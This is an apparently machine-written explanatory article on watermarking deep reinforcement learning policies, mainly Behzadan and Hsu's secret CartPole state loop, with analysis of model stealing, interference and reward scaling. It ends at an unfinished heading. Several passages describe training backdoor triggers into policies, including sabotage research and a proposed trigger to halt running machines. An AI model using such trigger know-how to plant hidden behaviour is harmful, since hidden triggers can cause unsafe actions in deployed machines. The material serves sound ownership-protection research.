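# Watermarking reinforcement learning policies with secret state sequences, to identify copies and to stop running agents

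## What is a policy, and why would its owner hide a mark in it?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A policy is the rule that the program uses to choose its actions from what it observes. Watermarking a policy means training a secret, recognisable response into it, so that its owner can later tell whether somebody else's machine runs a copy. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, proposed what they believed to be the first watermark for policies: a secret sequence of situations to which only the marked policy, or a copy of it, is likely to respond correctly. They tested whether the watermark could identify copies, and also suggested, but did not test, that an authorised person could use it to halt a running machine.

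### Learning to balance a pole

Their test case was CartPole, a standard exercise in which a pole stands on a cart, attached by an unpowered hinge, and the cart runs along a frictionless track. At every time step, the agent (the program that makes the decisions) receives the state, which consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent then picks one of two actions, pushing the cart left or right, always with the same force. It earns a reward of +1 for every step, according to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documentation. Each attempt, called an episode, starts with all four numbers at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. It ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps, so the highest possible score is 500.

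Nobody tells the agent which push is right. That is the big difference from training a classifier, a network that sorts inputs such as photographs into categories, because a classifier learns from examples that already carry the correct label. In CartPole a foolish push earns the same +1 as a wise one, and its cost may only show up many steps later, when the pole falls. So the agent has to maximise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with distant ones counting for less:

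$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps from now, $T$ is the last step of the episode, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Behzadan and Hsu used 0.99. With that value, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, and a full 500-step episode is worth about 99 at its start.

The formal model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, the rewards, and the discount factor. In CartPole, the physics of the cart and pole determines the transition probabilities. A policy, usually written $\pi$, maps each state to an action. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, while a stochastic one assigns a probability to each action and draws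 one according to those probabilities.

For anything bigger than a toy, the policy is a neural network. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the kind that Behzadan and Hsu later marked, the deep Q-network (DQN). Suppose someone knew the best return obtainable after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Call it $Q^*(s,a)$. Acting well would then be trivial: look up $Q^*$ for each action and take the highest. These ideal values obey an identity, the Bellman equation:

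$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

The value of an action is the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, $s'$, averaged over any randomness. During training, the network estimates the left side of the equation, and the agent's experience supplies a reward and a next state for the right side. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between the two sides. The agent occasionally takes a random action during training, because otherwise it would never gather data on actions that the network currently scores low.

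A DQN has one output per action, so a single pass through the network scores all of them. Mnih and colleagues gave theirs screen images from Atari games with between 4 and 18 possible actions. A CartPole network is far smaller, taking in four numbers and producing two scores.

The network will, however, produce two scores for *any* four numbers. The CartPole specification lists cart positions out to ±4.8 and pole angles out to ±24 degrees, but the episode ends when the cart passes ±2.4 or the pole passes ±12 degrees, so the agent never has to act beyond those points. An out-of-distribution state is an input unlike any the agent meets in its ordinary task. Ordinary training does little to determine how the network responds to such states, so the owner has some room to store a mark in those responses.

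### How a policy gets stolen

Behzadan and Hsu note that a trained policy is often just a file holding the network's weights and biases. Anyone with physical access to the device that runs the policy can probably extract the file, and preventing that access is often impractical or disproportionately expensive. Tekgul and Asokan (2023), in *FLARE*, add that policies can leak through flaws in the surrounding hardware or software.

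Robot policies are worth stealing, unlike a CartPole network. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a provider typically takes a base model that turns camera images and instructions into motor commands, adapts it with proprietary robot demonstrations and customer data, and keeps the result private. Customers use it through an online interface or as a sealed package on their own premises. Even a customer who never touches the weights can rename the service and resell it.

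A thief can also steal a policy without its file, by recording what the policy does in many states and training a new network to imitate it. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π∗s*, had already listed such extraction among the threats to reinforcement learning, but the 2019 watermark addresses only direct copying. The difference matters for a hidden mark because a copied file preserves every response the network would give, including those nobody has observed, while an imitation learns only from the recorded responses and may respond differently in other states. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020), replicas made by imitation reproduced the target's ordinary behaviour but not its watermark.

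### Watermarks, fingerprints and backdoors

Comparing a suspected copy's file with the original is difficult because the owner may struggle to get the suspect's file. Even with the file, a checksum of the weights can fail to match. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) point out in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* that a little further training changes the weights while the model goes on working as before. The owner therefore needs a trait that survives such training.

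A watermark is a trait of this sort that the owner adds deliberately. A fingerprint is one that the owner finds in the finished policy. Tekgul and Asokan, for example, search a policy for weaknesses peculiar to it, without changing its training. A backdoor is behaviour, trained into a policy, that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Security researchers usually use the word for sabotage, but owners can also install backdoors to identify their policies, and many watermarks work this way.

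The idea of hiding ownership marks is much older than deep learning. Engineers were putting them into digital images, audio and video in the 1990s. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, made the first attempt to mark a neural network, an image classifier. Their mark is a string of bits written into the weights of one layer. To read bit $j$, the owner combines the layer's (averaged) weights $w_i$ with a row of a secret matrix $X$ and checks the sign of the result:

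$$b_j = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_i X_{ji}\, w_i \ge 0, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

To write the string, they added a penalty for wrong bits to the training error. Training then settles on weights that classify images well and also encode the string, which is possible because many settings of a large network's weights work about equally well. On a standard set of small photographs, a classifier with a 256-bit mark had a test error of 7.97%, against 8.04% for one without, so the mark had essentially no effect on accuracy. The whole string also survived when the researchers pruned 65% of the parameters. The drawback is that the owner must read the suspect's weights to check for the mark, and a thief has no reason to hand them over.

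Adi and colleagues got around this with a backdoor. They picked a secret set of inputs, the trigger set $T$, gave each a deliberately wrong label, and trained the classifier to reproduce those labels. Their definition requires the model to misclassify at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs and to depart from the chosen wrong labels on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $T$. The owner can then submit the trigger inputs to a suspect model and check for the chosen wrong labels, which an independently trained model would be unlikely to reproduce.

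Behzadan and Hsu applied the trigger idea to policies a year later. Theirs was the only other policy watermark that Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021) knew of when they published a rival method in *Temporal Watermarks for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*.

### Why a policy is harder to mark than a classifier

A policy's action changes the state it has to deal with next, so one abnormal response can upset everything that follows, as Chen and colleagues stress, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph can still label the next one correctly. In CartPole the worst outcome is a fallen pole, but a robot arm or a car that gives a deliberately odd response to a trigger might hit someone. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, consider the direct use of backdoors unsafe for robots for these reasons, and their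 own method keeps the test separate from the process that produces real movements.

It is also less clear which responses would identify a copy. A photograph of a dog has a correct label, but Tekgul and Asokan note that a state in a control task has no single predefined best action. When the pole is upright and nearly still, a push either way is recoverable, so two good policies may well differ, and their disagreement is only weak evidence that they are unrelated. When the pole is toppling to the right, any competent policy pushes right, so agreement is no evidence that one policy is a copy of the other. Sun and colleagues see the same problem with agreement in robots, where separately trained policies can succeed at a task in very similar ways.

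Having few actions also makes copies harder to identify. If a policy has only two actions and responds to an unfamiliar state roughly at random, it will give the owner's secret response about half the time. A match on one secret state therefore can't identify a copy, so the owner has to combine evidence from many responses.

### What the tester can get at

How much a tester can find out depends on their access to the policy. A tester with weight access can read the network, as the method of Uchida and colleagues requires. A tester with query access can feed the policy chosen inputs and record its actions, but cannot read the network. A tester with observation-only access can only watch the machine behave.

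*Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025) addresses the observation-only case, where the evidence might be motion capture or video footage. This case is hard because the policy issues motor commands but the camera records only the resulting movement. The robot's inertia and friction, a camera clock that does not match the policy's, and a lot of noise obscure the relationship between the two.

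Real tests don't always fit these categories. Liu and colleagues assume that the tester can run the suspect robot but can record only the commands that reach its motors. Their model may output 32 numbers per step, of which a single-arm robot uses 7, and the thief may have smoothed or delayed those 7. Sun and colleagues need to replace parts of the suspect network with their own during the test, which requires more than query access but less than full access to the weights.

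Researchers use the terms "white-box" and "black-box" differently. Chen and colleagues call their test black-box because the owner sees only the actions that the policy produces in a given environment. Amir and colleagues class the same method, along with the 2019 scheme, as white-box because such tests need internal states, logs of actions or a special trigger environment. Both labels make sense, since Chen's tester never opens the network but does have to put the agent into chosen states, which nobody can do with security-camera footage. It is clearer to say that Chen's method and the 2019 scheme both need query access.

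### What a mark has to achieve

Researchers who design marks and fingerprints usually begin with a list of requirements. The names vary, but four demands cover most of the ground.

| Requirement | Uchida and colleagues | Adi and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Tekgul and Asokan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave ordinary performance intact | fidelity | functionality-preserving | functionality-preserving | not listed |
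| Be recognisable in a copy | not listed | correctness | not listed | effectiveness |
| Avoid false accusations | not listed | non-trivial ownership | not listed | integrity |
| Survive changes to the copy | robustness | unremovability | robustness | robustness |

Ordinary performance is how well the policy does the job its owner built it for, as measured, for example, by its CartPole score out of 500. Tekgul and Asokan can leave it off their list because a fingerprint does not alter the policy.

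The gaps in the third row are more worrying. A test's false accusation rate is the share of independently made policies that it wrongly calls copies. Most tests produce a score and compare it with a threshold. A lenient threshold catches more of the copies that a thief has altered, but it also accuses more innocent people. A court therefore can't learn much from a detection rate alone. (Chen and colleagues do measure errors in their experiments, even though their list has no entry for them.) Someone could also claim ownership falsely on purpose. Adi and colleagues use "non-trivial ownership" to mean that nobody can prepare a key in advance that would "prove" ownership of models they have never seen.

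A mark should survive the usual changes to a stolen policy, which are fine-tuning (further training on new data) and compression (shrinking the network). No mark can stop a thief with enough data and computing power from training a new model from scratch, and Adi and colleagues exclude that case from their definition. Tekgul and Asokan also count a mark as successful if the thief can defeat the test only by badly damaging the policy's performance. The owner can reasonably ask that removing the mark take away most of what the thief gained by stealing the policy.

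Some lists include further requirements. Uchida and colleagues ask for capacity, meaning room for a long message, and suggest giving each recipient's copy its own mark so that the owner can trace a leak. Chen and colleagues want trigger states that the agent could meet in its normal work, because a thief who notices a strange input can falsify the response. They also want the marked behaviour to do no damage when it appears. This last requirement would matter even more for a trigger meant to halt a running machine, because a false match would stop a machine that was working properly.

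## How is a policy trained to answer a secret sequence of states?

Behzadan and Hsu mark a policy by training it on a second, much smaller task. The agent trains mostly on its ordinary task in the main environment, $E_M$, but the training program occasionally moves it to an artificial watermark environment, $E_W$, made up of a few secret states. In each secret state, one action earns a reward and leads to another secret state, while any other action earns a penalty. The same network learns both tasks. To test a suspect policy, the owner runs it in the watermark environment and checks whether it follows the secret sequence.

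### Fitting two tasks into one network

The main environment is an ordinary MDP with states $S$, actions $A$, transition probabilities $P$, rewards $R$ and discount factor $\gamma$. Behzadan and Hsu assume that the agent may take any action in any state. The watermark environment has the same discount factor but its own states $S'$, actions $A'$, transitions $P'$ and rewards $R'$. It has to meet five conditions:

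1. The two sets of states have no member in common, so $S \cap S' = \emptyset$. A network gives one set of scores per state. If a secret state also came up in ordinary work, the two tasks could demand different actions there, and the network could satisfy only one of them.
2. A state consists of the same number of values in both environments. A CartPole network has four inputs, so every secret state must also be four numbers.
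3. The actions are the same, $A = A'$. The network has one output per action, and the secret responses have to come out of those same outputs.
4. Transitions and rewards in the watermark environment are deterministic. The same action in the same state always brings the same reward and the same next state, so the owner knows exactly which route a marked policy should take.
5. Episodes in both environments have the same maximum number of steps. The paper gives no reason for this one, but in the CartPole experiment it puts both scores on the same scale, with a maximum of 500.

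The secret route consists of links. A link is a pair of secret states, $s'_t$ and $s'_{t+1}$, such that exactly one action, written $a_w(s'_t)$, leads from the first to the second. The reward depends only on whether the agent picks that action:

$$R'(s'_t, a) = \begin{cases} +c & \text{if } a = a_w(s'_t) \\ -c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is a positive number, the same for every link. The watermark environment also has a terminal state, which ends the episode.

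A straight route through only a handful of secret states would end after a few steps, so Behzadan and Hsu make the route a loop. They describe this as letting one state be the destination of one link and the source of another, but that is also true of any state in the middle of a straight chain. The route is a loop because its last link leads back to the first state. A policy that gives the right answer at each state can then keep going around until it reaches the step limit.

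Using more secret states and more varied answers makes a policy less likely to follow the loop by accident, but it also lengthens the joint training, because the agent has to discover every answer by trial and error. In each secret state, the agent has only one wrong action to rule out in CartPole, but it would have 17 in an Atari game with 18 actions.

### The joint MDP

Because the two sets of states don't overlap, Behzadan and Hsu can treat the two tasks as a single one, the joint MDP, whose states are all the members of $S$ and $S'$ together. Its transition probabilities are simply those of whichever environment the agent is in:

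$$P_{\text{joint}}(s_1, a, s_2) = \begin{cases} P(s_1, a, s_2) & \text{if } s_1, s_2 \in S \\ P'(s_1, a, s_2) & \text{if } s_1, s_2 \in S' \end{cases}$$

The rewards follow the same pattern. The definition doesn't cover the case where $s_1$ is in one set and $s_2$ in the other, but those probabilities must be zero, since otherwise the transition probabilities from a state would add up to more than 1. So no action can take the agent from a CartPole state to a secret state or back, and only the training program switches it from one set to the other, between episodes.

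Because of this separation, one policy can in principle be optimal for both tasks. In the Bellman equation, the value of an action depends on the reward and on the values of the states that can follow. Only CartPole states can follow a CartPole state, so adding the secret states doesn't change the ideal CartPole values, and adding CartPole doesn't change the ideal values for the secret states. But a real network stores both tasks in the same weights, so learning one can disturb the other, and only an experiment can show whether ordinary performance survives.

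### The four secret states

For their CartPole experiment, Behzadan and Hsu built a watermark environment with four secret states and a terminal state. The cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity are zero in all five. The reward $c$ is 1.

| State | Cart position | Pole angle | Action that earns +1 | Next state after that action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −25° | 1 (push right) | 2 |
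| 2 | −5 | +25° | 0 (push left) | 3 |
| 3 | +5 | −25° | 1 (push right) | 4 |
| 4 | +5 | +25° | 0 (push left) | 1 |
| Terminal | −6 | −26° | none | none, the episode is over |

The fourth column follows the rule that the correct action in state $i$ is $i \bmod 2$, the remainder after dividing $i$ by 2. The correct action leads to state $(i \bmod 4) + 1$, so states 1, 2 and 3 lead to states 2, 3 and 4, and state 4 leads back to state 1. The other action always leads to the terminal state and a reward of −1.

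All four states have a cart position outside CartPole's listed range of ±4.8 and a pole angle outside its listed range of ±24 degrees. Only position and angle could guarantee that a state was new, because the specification puts no limits on the two velocities.

The watermark environment is a small table that maps the current state and the policy's action to the next state and the reward. It doesn't simulate physics, so it can include transitions that no real cart could make. Between states 2 and 3, for example, the cart jumps ten units to the right and the pole flips to the other side, with zero velocity.

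The table also has a pattern that the paper doesn't mention. In CartPole, a negative angle means that the pole leans left and a positive angle means that it leans right. Pushing the cart towards the lean catches the pole, but in all four secret states the correct answer is to push away from the lean, whatever the cart's position. The network can therefore learn one rule instead of four unrelated facts, which is to push away from the lean when the angle is enormous.

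### A run that succeeds and a run that fails

Suppose a watermarked policy starts an episode in state 1. Its network receives the four numbers (−5, 0, −25, 0) and scores "right" higher than "left", so the policy pushes right. It earns +1 and receives state 2, (−5, 0, 25, 0). There it pushes left, earns another +1 and receives state 3, (5, 0, −25, 0). It pushes right, receives state 4, (5, 0, 25, 0), then pushes left and returns to state 1 with four points after four steps. If it repeats this cycle for the full 500 steps, it completes 125 cycles and scores 500.

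Now take an unmarked policy that happens to push right in states 1, 2 and 3. It earns +1 in state 1. In state 2 the pole leans right, so the policy pushes right, as it would to keep a real pole from falling. The environment moves to the terminal state, subtracts a point and ends the episode. The policy scores 0 after two steps and never reaches state 3, where it would have answered correctly.

A run of $k$ correct answers followed by a mistake scores $k - 1$. A policy that always pushed towards the lean, even at these impossible angles, would make a mistake on its first move and score −1.

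### Why the agent learns the route quickly

The watermark task is far easier than balancing a pole, and the Bellman equation shows by how much. If the policy answers correctly for ever, each correct answer is worth $V$, where

$$V = 1 + 0.99\,V, \quad \text{so} \quad V = 100$$

A wrong answer has a value of −1, because the episode ends and no further reward follows. Once training has settled, the value of the correct action should exceed that of the wrong one by about 101. (Counting only the 500 steps of an episode makes $V$ slightly smaller.) In CartPole, by contrast, the pole usually recovers from a single bad push, so the two actions have similar values in a typical state, and the network has to estimate them accurately to pick the better one.

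The agent doesn't need to learn those long-run values to choose correctly, because a right answer immediately earns +1 and a wrong one −1. In CartPole, the consequences of a mistake come later. The watermark environment also takes little exploration, since its four states and two actions allow only eight possible transitions.

Behzadan and Hsu suggest setting two switching frequencies, one for leaving the main environment and one for returning to it, so that the agent visits the watermark environment less often and has more opportunities to explore the harder main task. In their experiment, the agent alternated between ten CartPole episodes and one watermark episode.

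A DQN can learn from only one watermark episode in eleven, even though most of these episodes end after a step or two early in training, because it stores every transition in a replay memory and trains on samples from that store. As *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) explains, this lets it use a rare experience for more than one update. The replay memory in the 2019 experiment held 50,000 transitions, half of the 100,000 steps that the paper lists for training, so a watermark transition could stay available for a long time.

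Behzadan and Hsu also used prioritised replay, in which the training algorithm picks transitions more often when the network's current estimate for them is badly wrong. This helps with a rare task because the algorithm keeps replaying the secret states that the network still gets wrong. Chen and colleagues later chose prioritised replay for this purpose when they watermarked a DQN by a different method.

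Apart from the switch between environments, this was ordinary DQN training. The learning rate was 0.001, and learning began after 1,000 steps. A second copy of the network supplied the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. It was updated to match the first only every 500 steps, so that the target didn't shift with every update. The agent explored by adding random noise to the network's weights (parameter-space noise), and the exploration rate fell to its final value of 2% over the first tenth of training.

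### What the experiment found

After training, Behzadan and Hsu switched exploration off and ran the marked policy in both environments. They did the same with three unmarked policies, one trained with DQN, one with A2C and one with PPO2. A2C and PPO2 train a network to output action probabilities directly. Each figure is the mean score over 100 episodes.

| Policy | CartPole | Watermark environment |
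|---|---|---|
| DQN, marked | 500 | 500 |
| DQN, unmarked | 500 | 1.4 |
| A2C, unmarked | 500 | 2.81 |
| PPO2, unmarked | 500 | 2.43 |

The marked policy averaged the maximum of 500 on the secret loop, so it followed the loop to the end in all 100 episodes. It also got a perfect CartPole score, like the unmarked policies. None of the three unmarked policies could follow the loop for more than a few steps on average. At least on this task, then, ordinary DQN training can teach a policy the secret responses, and policies without that training don't show them. However, three unmarked policies are a small comparison group, and the paper doesn't say whether each row stands for one training run or several.

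During training, the marked policy's score in the watermark environment stayed below 500 even after it had levelled off. Behzadan and Hsu attribute this to exploration, and a simple calculation supports that explanation. If the agent acts at random 2% of the time and half of those random actions are right by luck, it makes a mistake in about one step in 100. A mistake ends a watermark episode, so the average run would last only about 100 steps. This is a rough estimate, because noise in the weights doesn't produce independent random actions. In CartPole, one wrong push rarely ends the episode, so the same amount of exploration lowers the score much less.

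### The policy doesn't know that there is a sequence

The policy in the experiment has no memory, so it cannot recognise a secret series of states, although the phrase "sequential triggers" in the paper's title suggests that it can.

A DQN computes its scores only from its current input. Mnih and colleagues gave theirs an input of fixed length, because histories of arbitrary length are awkward to feed into a network. For Atari games, that input was the last four screens. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, point out that such a network cannot master a game that requires remembering anything older. In CartPole, the input covers only the present moment, but it includes the velocities of the cart and the pole, so a player can do well without remembering earlier states.

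The marked policy's response to state 3 therefore doesn't depend on whether state 2 came before it. It would push right if state 3 came first, ten times in a row, or alone in the middle of a CartPole episode. The policy has learned four separate responses, and it would give the same answer to each state if they came in the order 3, 1, 4, 2. The sequence exists only in the watermark environment, which selects the next state based on each answer.

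A full run of 500 steps therefore asks the policy the same four questions 125 times each. For a deterministic policy the repeats add nothing, and a tester could learn just as much from four single queries. This limits how much a perfect score can prove. (Repeats are more useful with a stochastic policy, because they reveal how often it picks each action.)

Lounici, Njeh and colleagues, in *Yes We can*, a follow-up that compares watermarks for several kinds of model, did without the sequence altogether. They trained a CartPole network with double Q-learning, a close relative of the DQN method, and at random moments during training they replaced the current state with one from a trigger set. They tried three ways of making the triggers:

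| Trigger states | Correct answers, marked policy | Correct answers, unmarked policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 82% | 50% |
| Three ordinary values and one outlier | 96% | 0% |
| Ordinary states with a fixed pattern inserted | 98% | 0% |

The random-number and outlier sets each had 100 triggers. In all three cases the network learned most of its secret answers, even though no loop or separate environment linked the states. The random triggers were the hardest, perhaps because their answers were also random and followed no common rule. So a Q-network can learn responses to isolated states, and the loop in the 2019 scheme is a convenient way to organise the training and the test.

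Later researchers describe Behzadan and Hsu's scheme differently. Chen and colleagues call it a sequential pattern of states and actions from an extra environment. *Embedding Information in Policy Randomness* (2026) describes it as "designated state-action patterns" and uses "sequential" only for Chen and colleagues' own method. The 2026 description is more accurate for the policy that Behzadan and Hsu actually trained.

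A policy with memory could in principle learn to give its secret answer to state 3 only after states 1 and 2 had appeared in order. Hausknecht and Stone gave a DQN memory by replacing one layer with a recurrent layer, which passes information from each step to the next. They tested it on a version of the video game Pong in which the screen went blank at random half the time. Although the network received only one frame per step, it played well, and some of its internal units responded to events that no single frame can show, such as the ball bouncing off a paddle. The 2019 construction would need changing to teach a policy to respond only to the full sequence, because its rewards depend only on the current state and action. Memory would matter for a trigger that halts a machine, since a policy without it responds to one stray secret state as readily as to the whole sequence.

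### Gaps in the description

Behzadan and Hsu's short paper, published in the proceedings of a 2019 workshop on AI safety, leaves out several details needed to repeat the experiment. It doesn't describe the layers of the network. Its list of settings gives 100,000 training steps, but the training plot runs to 300,000, without an explanation. It describes the watermark environment as a customised version of one from OpenAI Gym, a toolkit of standard tasks for training agents, but doesn't name the library that trained the DQN. Six of the listed settings match the defaults in the *DQN* documentation for Stable Baselines, a code library from the same period. If the researchers used that library with its standard network, the policy had two layers of 64 units each, but this is a guess.

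A more important omission is the state in which a watermark episode starts. The marked policy scores 500 from any of the four states, but the other scores depend on the starting state. For example, an unmarked, deterministic policy that answers only state 4 wrongly scores 2 from state 1, because it gives three right answers and then fails. From states 2, 3 and 4 it scores 1, 0 and −1. The starting state also affects training. If every episode begins in state 1, the agent doesn't see state 4 until it has answered three states correctly.

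The published scores are hard to explain, and we can't tell from them which start was used. With a fixed start, a deterministic policy would do the same thing in all 100 episodes, so its mean would be a whole number. With starts spread evenly over the four states, a deterministic policy that hadn't learned the whole loop would have an expected mean of at most 0.5, the average of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The unmarked DQN's 1.4 fits neither case. The A2C and PPO2 scores are above 2, the most that any deterministic policy can get in one episode without completing the loop. Those two policies may have drawn their actions at random, as PPO2 policies do by default in Stable Baselines, but DQN policies in that library don't. Or the researchers may have counted the steps in each episode instead of adding up the rewards. A failed run would then score two points more, while a perfect run would still score 500.

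The paper also leaves the unit of the pole angle unclear. It lists the secret angles as −25 and 25, next to a CartPole range given in degrees. But CartPole reports angles to the agent in radians, according to the Farama Foundation, and 24 degrees is about 0.418 radians. If the researchers converted their secret angles to radians, the network received about ±0.436, roughly twice the largest angle at which it has to act in an ordinary episode. If they entered 25 without converting it, the network received a number about 120 times that largest angle, equivalent to a pole that has spun almost four full turns.

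The states are disjoint from CartPole's either way, since the cart position of ±5 is already out of range. But the two versions are different experiments. An angle of 0.436 is close enough to CartPole's usual angles that the network probably pushes towards the lean there too, so it must learn to do the opposite just beyond the angles where pushing towards the lean balances the pole. An angle of 25 is so far away that the network can much more easily change its answer without affecting how it balances the pole.

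## Does the marked policy still do its ordinary job as well?

The marked policy in the 2019 experiment did as well on CartPole as the unmarked ones, as far as the scores can show. But they all got the maximum score, so the marked policy could have lost some skill without its score dropping. In theory, the mark doesn't reduce performance at all, but that guarantee doesn't extend to a neural network.

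### Why the mark is free in theory

Suppose the agent kept its estimates in a table, with one entry for each combination of state and action. (CartPole's states are continuous, so a real table would have to round them.) In the joint MDP, the ideal value of action $a$ in an ordinary state $s$ is

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \left[ \sum_{s_2 \in S} P_{\text{joint}}(s,a,s_2) \max_{a'} Q^*(s_2,a') + \sum_{s_2 \in S'} P_{\text{joint}}(s,a,s_2) \max_{a'} Q^*(s_2,a') \right]$$

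No action leads from CartPole to a secret state, so every probability in the second sum is zero, which leaves the equation for CartPole alone. With a discount factor below 1, these equations have only one solution, so the ideal CartPole values are the same with or without the mark, however large the loop's reward per step.

Learning stays separate too. After each step, the algorithm changes only the entry for the state and action that just occurred, and it computes the new value from the entries for the next state. A watermark episode therefore never reads or changes a CartPole entry, and the mark's only drawback is the extra training time.

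In theory, a trigger need not harm ordinary performance even without this isolation. Researchers who study sabotage usually let ordinary states lead to trigger states, because an attacker wants the trigger to work in the middle of a task. The second sum is then no longer zero, and a careless design could make the agent seek out or avoid certain ordinary states. *SleeperNets* (2024) proves that, in its altered task, a policy is optimal on the ordinary states exactly when it is optimal in the original task. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which an agent that gives the trigger response carries on as if the trigger had never appeared. But these are also results about optimal policies, and a trained network may not reach the optimum.

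### Why a network can lose skill anyway

A network has no separate entries. When it practises the loop, training shifts the weights by a small step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that reduces the watermark error, $L_W$. The same shift changes the CartPole error, $L_M$, by approximately

$$\Delta L_M \approx -\alpha\, \nabla L_M \cdot \nabla L_W$$

Each gradient, $\nabla L$, lists how strongly the error responds to each weight. If the product of the two gradients is positive, practising the loop also improves balancing. If it is negative, practising the loop makes balancing worse, which *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) calls gradient conflict. In a table, the two errors depend on different entries, so the product is zero.

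Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment that looks a lot like the joint MDP. They used two unconnected rooms, each a 20-by-20 grid, whose best routes ran in opposite directions. The agent's input always included the room number. A third of the way through training, the researchers moved the agent from room 1 to room 2 and left it there. A DQN's performance in room 1 collapsed. An agent with a simpler representation, which shared no features between the rooms, kept its room 1 performance.

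So disjoint states don't protect a network from interference. The experiment was harsher than the watermark training, though, because the DQN never went back to room 1. Behzadan and Hsu's agent kept returning to CartPole, and its replay memory mixed experience from both tasks.

The secret answers may still conflict with the policy's ordinary job in CartPole, because they reverse the usual response to a leaning pole, possibly at angles not far beyond the ordinary range.

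A bigger network would not obviously reduce interference. Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained hundreds of agents on CartPole and another control task, using an algorithm very similar to DQN, and agents with larger hidden layers tended to have more interference. Using a separate target network, as the 2019 experiment did, reduced it. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) reports interference even between parts of a single game. Neither greater network capacity nor longer training reproduced the gains from controlling for it.

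More hopefully, *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) finds that in language models, tasks interfere less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. However, its analysis covers GRPO, an algorithm that raises or lowers the probability of the model's own answers according to their reward. The result may not carry over to a DQN, which fits numerical targets.

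### How large should the watermark reward be?

In a table the size of the watermark reward, $c$, makes no difference to CartPole. In a network it can matter a lot. With $c = 1$, as in the 2019 experiment, a perfect episode is worth the same in both environments:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{499} 0.99^t = \frac{1 - 0.99^{500}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 99.3$$

If $c$ were 100, a perfect run around the loop would be worth about 9,930, and a 1% error in estimating that value would be as large as the entire value of a CartPole episode. Large errors produce large updates, so the secret states would dominate training. Prioritised replay would make this worse by selecting those transitions more often. Some DQN programs limit the size of each update, which would soften the effect, but the network would then need many more updates to reach such large values. With $c = 0.01$, the whole loop would be worth only about 1,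 and the network might not learn it well.

In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) showed how badly unequal reward scales can hurt training on several tasks at once. They trained one network on 57 Atari games with very different scoring systems. Its median score was 0.3%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. The median rose to 107% when they used a running average and standard deviation to rescale each game's returns, so that every game had a similar influence on training.

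Equal rewards don't guarantee equal influence either. Hessel and colleagues note that the size of the updates also depends on how often rewards arrive and how good the agent already is. An agent that drops the pole after 50 steps gets a CartPole return of about 39, while one that has mastered the loop can already get 99 there. For part of training, the easy loop task could therefore influence the agent more than the harder CartPole task, even with $c = 1$.

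### Why the loop score stayed below 500 during training

The likely cause is exploration, as Behzadan and Hsu suggested. With 2% random actions, half of them wrong, the average number of correct steps before a mistake or the 500-step limit would be

$$\sum_{k=1}^{500} 0.99^k \approx 98$$

Fewer than 1% of episodes would reach the limit. This calculation is an illustration and does not come from the 2019 paper, whose agent explored through parameter-space noise.

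That kind of noise produces a very different pattern. *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version in which the training program disturbs the network's weights at the start of an episode and keeps the disturbance fixed until the end, so within an episode the agent always takes the same action in the same state. On a loop of four states, it either makes a mistake within its first four actions or makes none. An average score of 400 would mean that about one episode in five failed almost at once and the rest were perfect.

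The 2% in the 2019 settings may still describe the amount of noise. Plappert and colleagues adjust the disturbance until the noisy policy differs from the original about as much as if a chosen percentage of its actions were random. In their Atari experiments, they also made 1% of actions truly random. With those random actions, even an agent whose disturbed network gave all four correct answers would average only about 183 correct steps.

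The network can still learn the right values under either kind of exploration. A DQN's training target is calculated as if the agent will take the best action in the next state, whatever it actually does there, so the network can learn the full value of the loop even from episodes that end early. This fits the marked policy's perfect score once the researchers switched exploration off.

Behzadan and Hsu report that the mark increased the amount of training needed, but they give no figure. They ran ten CartPole episodes for every watermark episode, so if every episode lasts 500 steps, the watermark loop takes up one step in eleven, or roughly 9%. But if the agent has mastered the loop and still drops the pole after 50 steps, the ten CartPole episodes total only 500 steps, the same as one perfect watermark episode. Half of the agent's new experience would then come from four states it already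 knows. Switching environments after a fixed number of steps, rather than episodes, would avoid this.

### What a perfect CartPole score can hide

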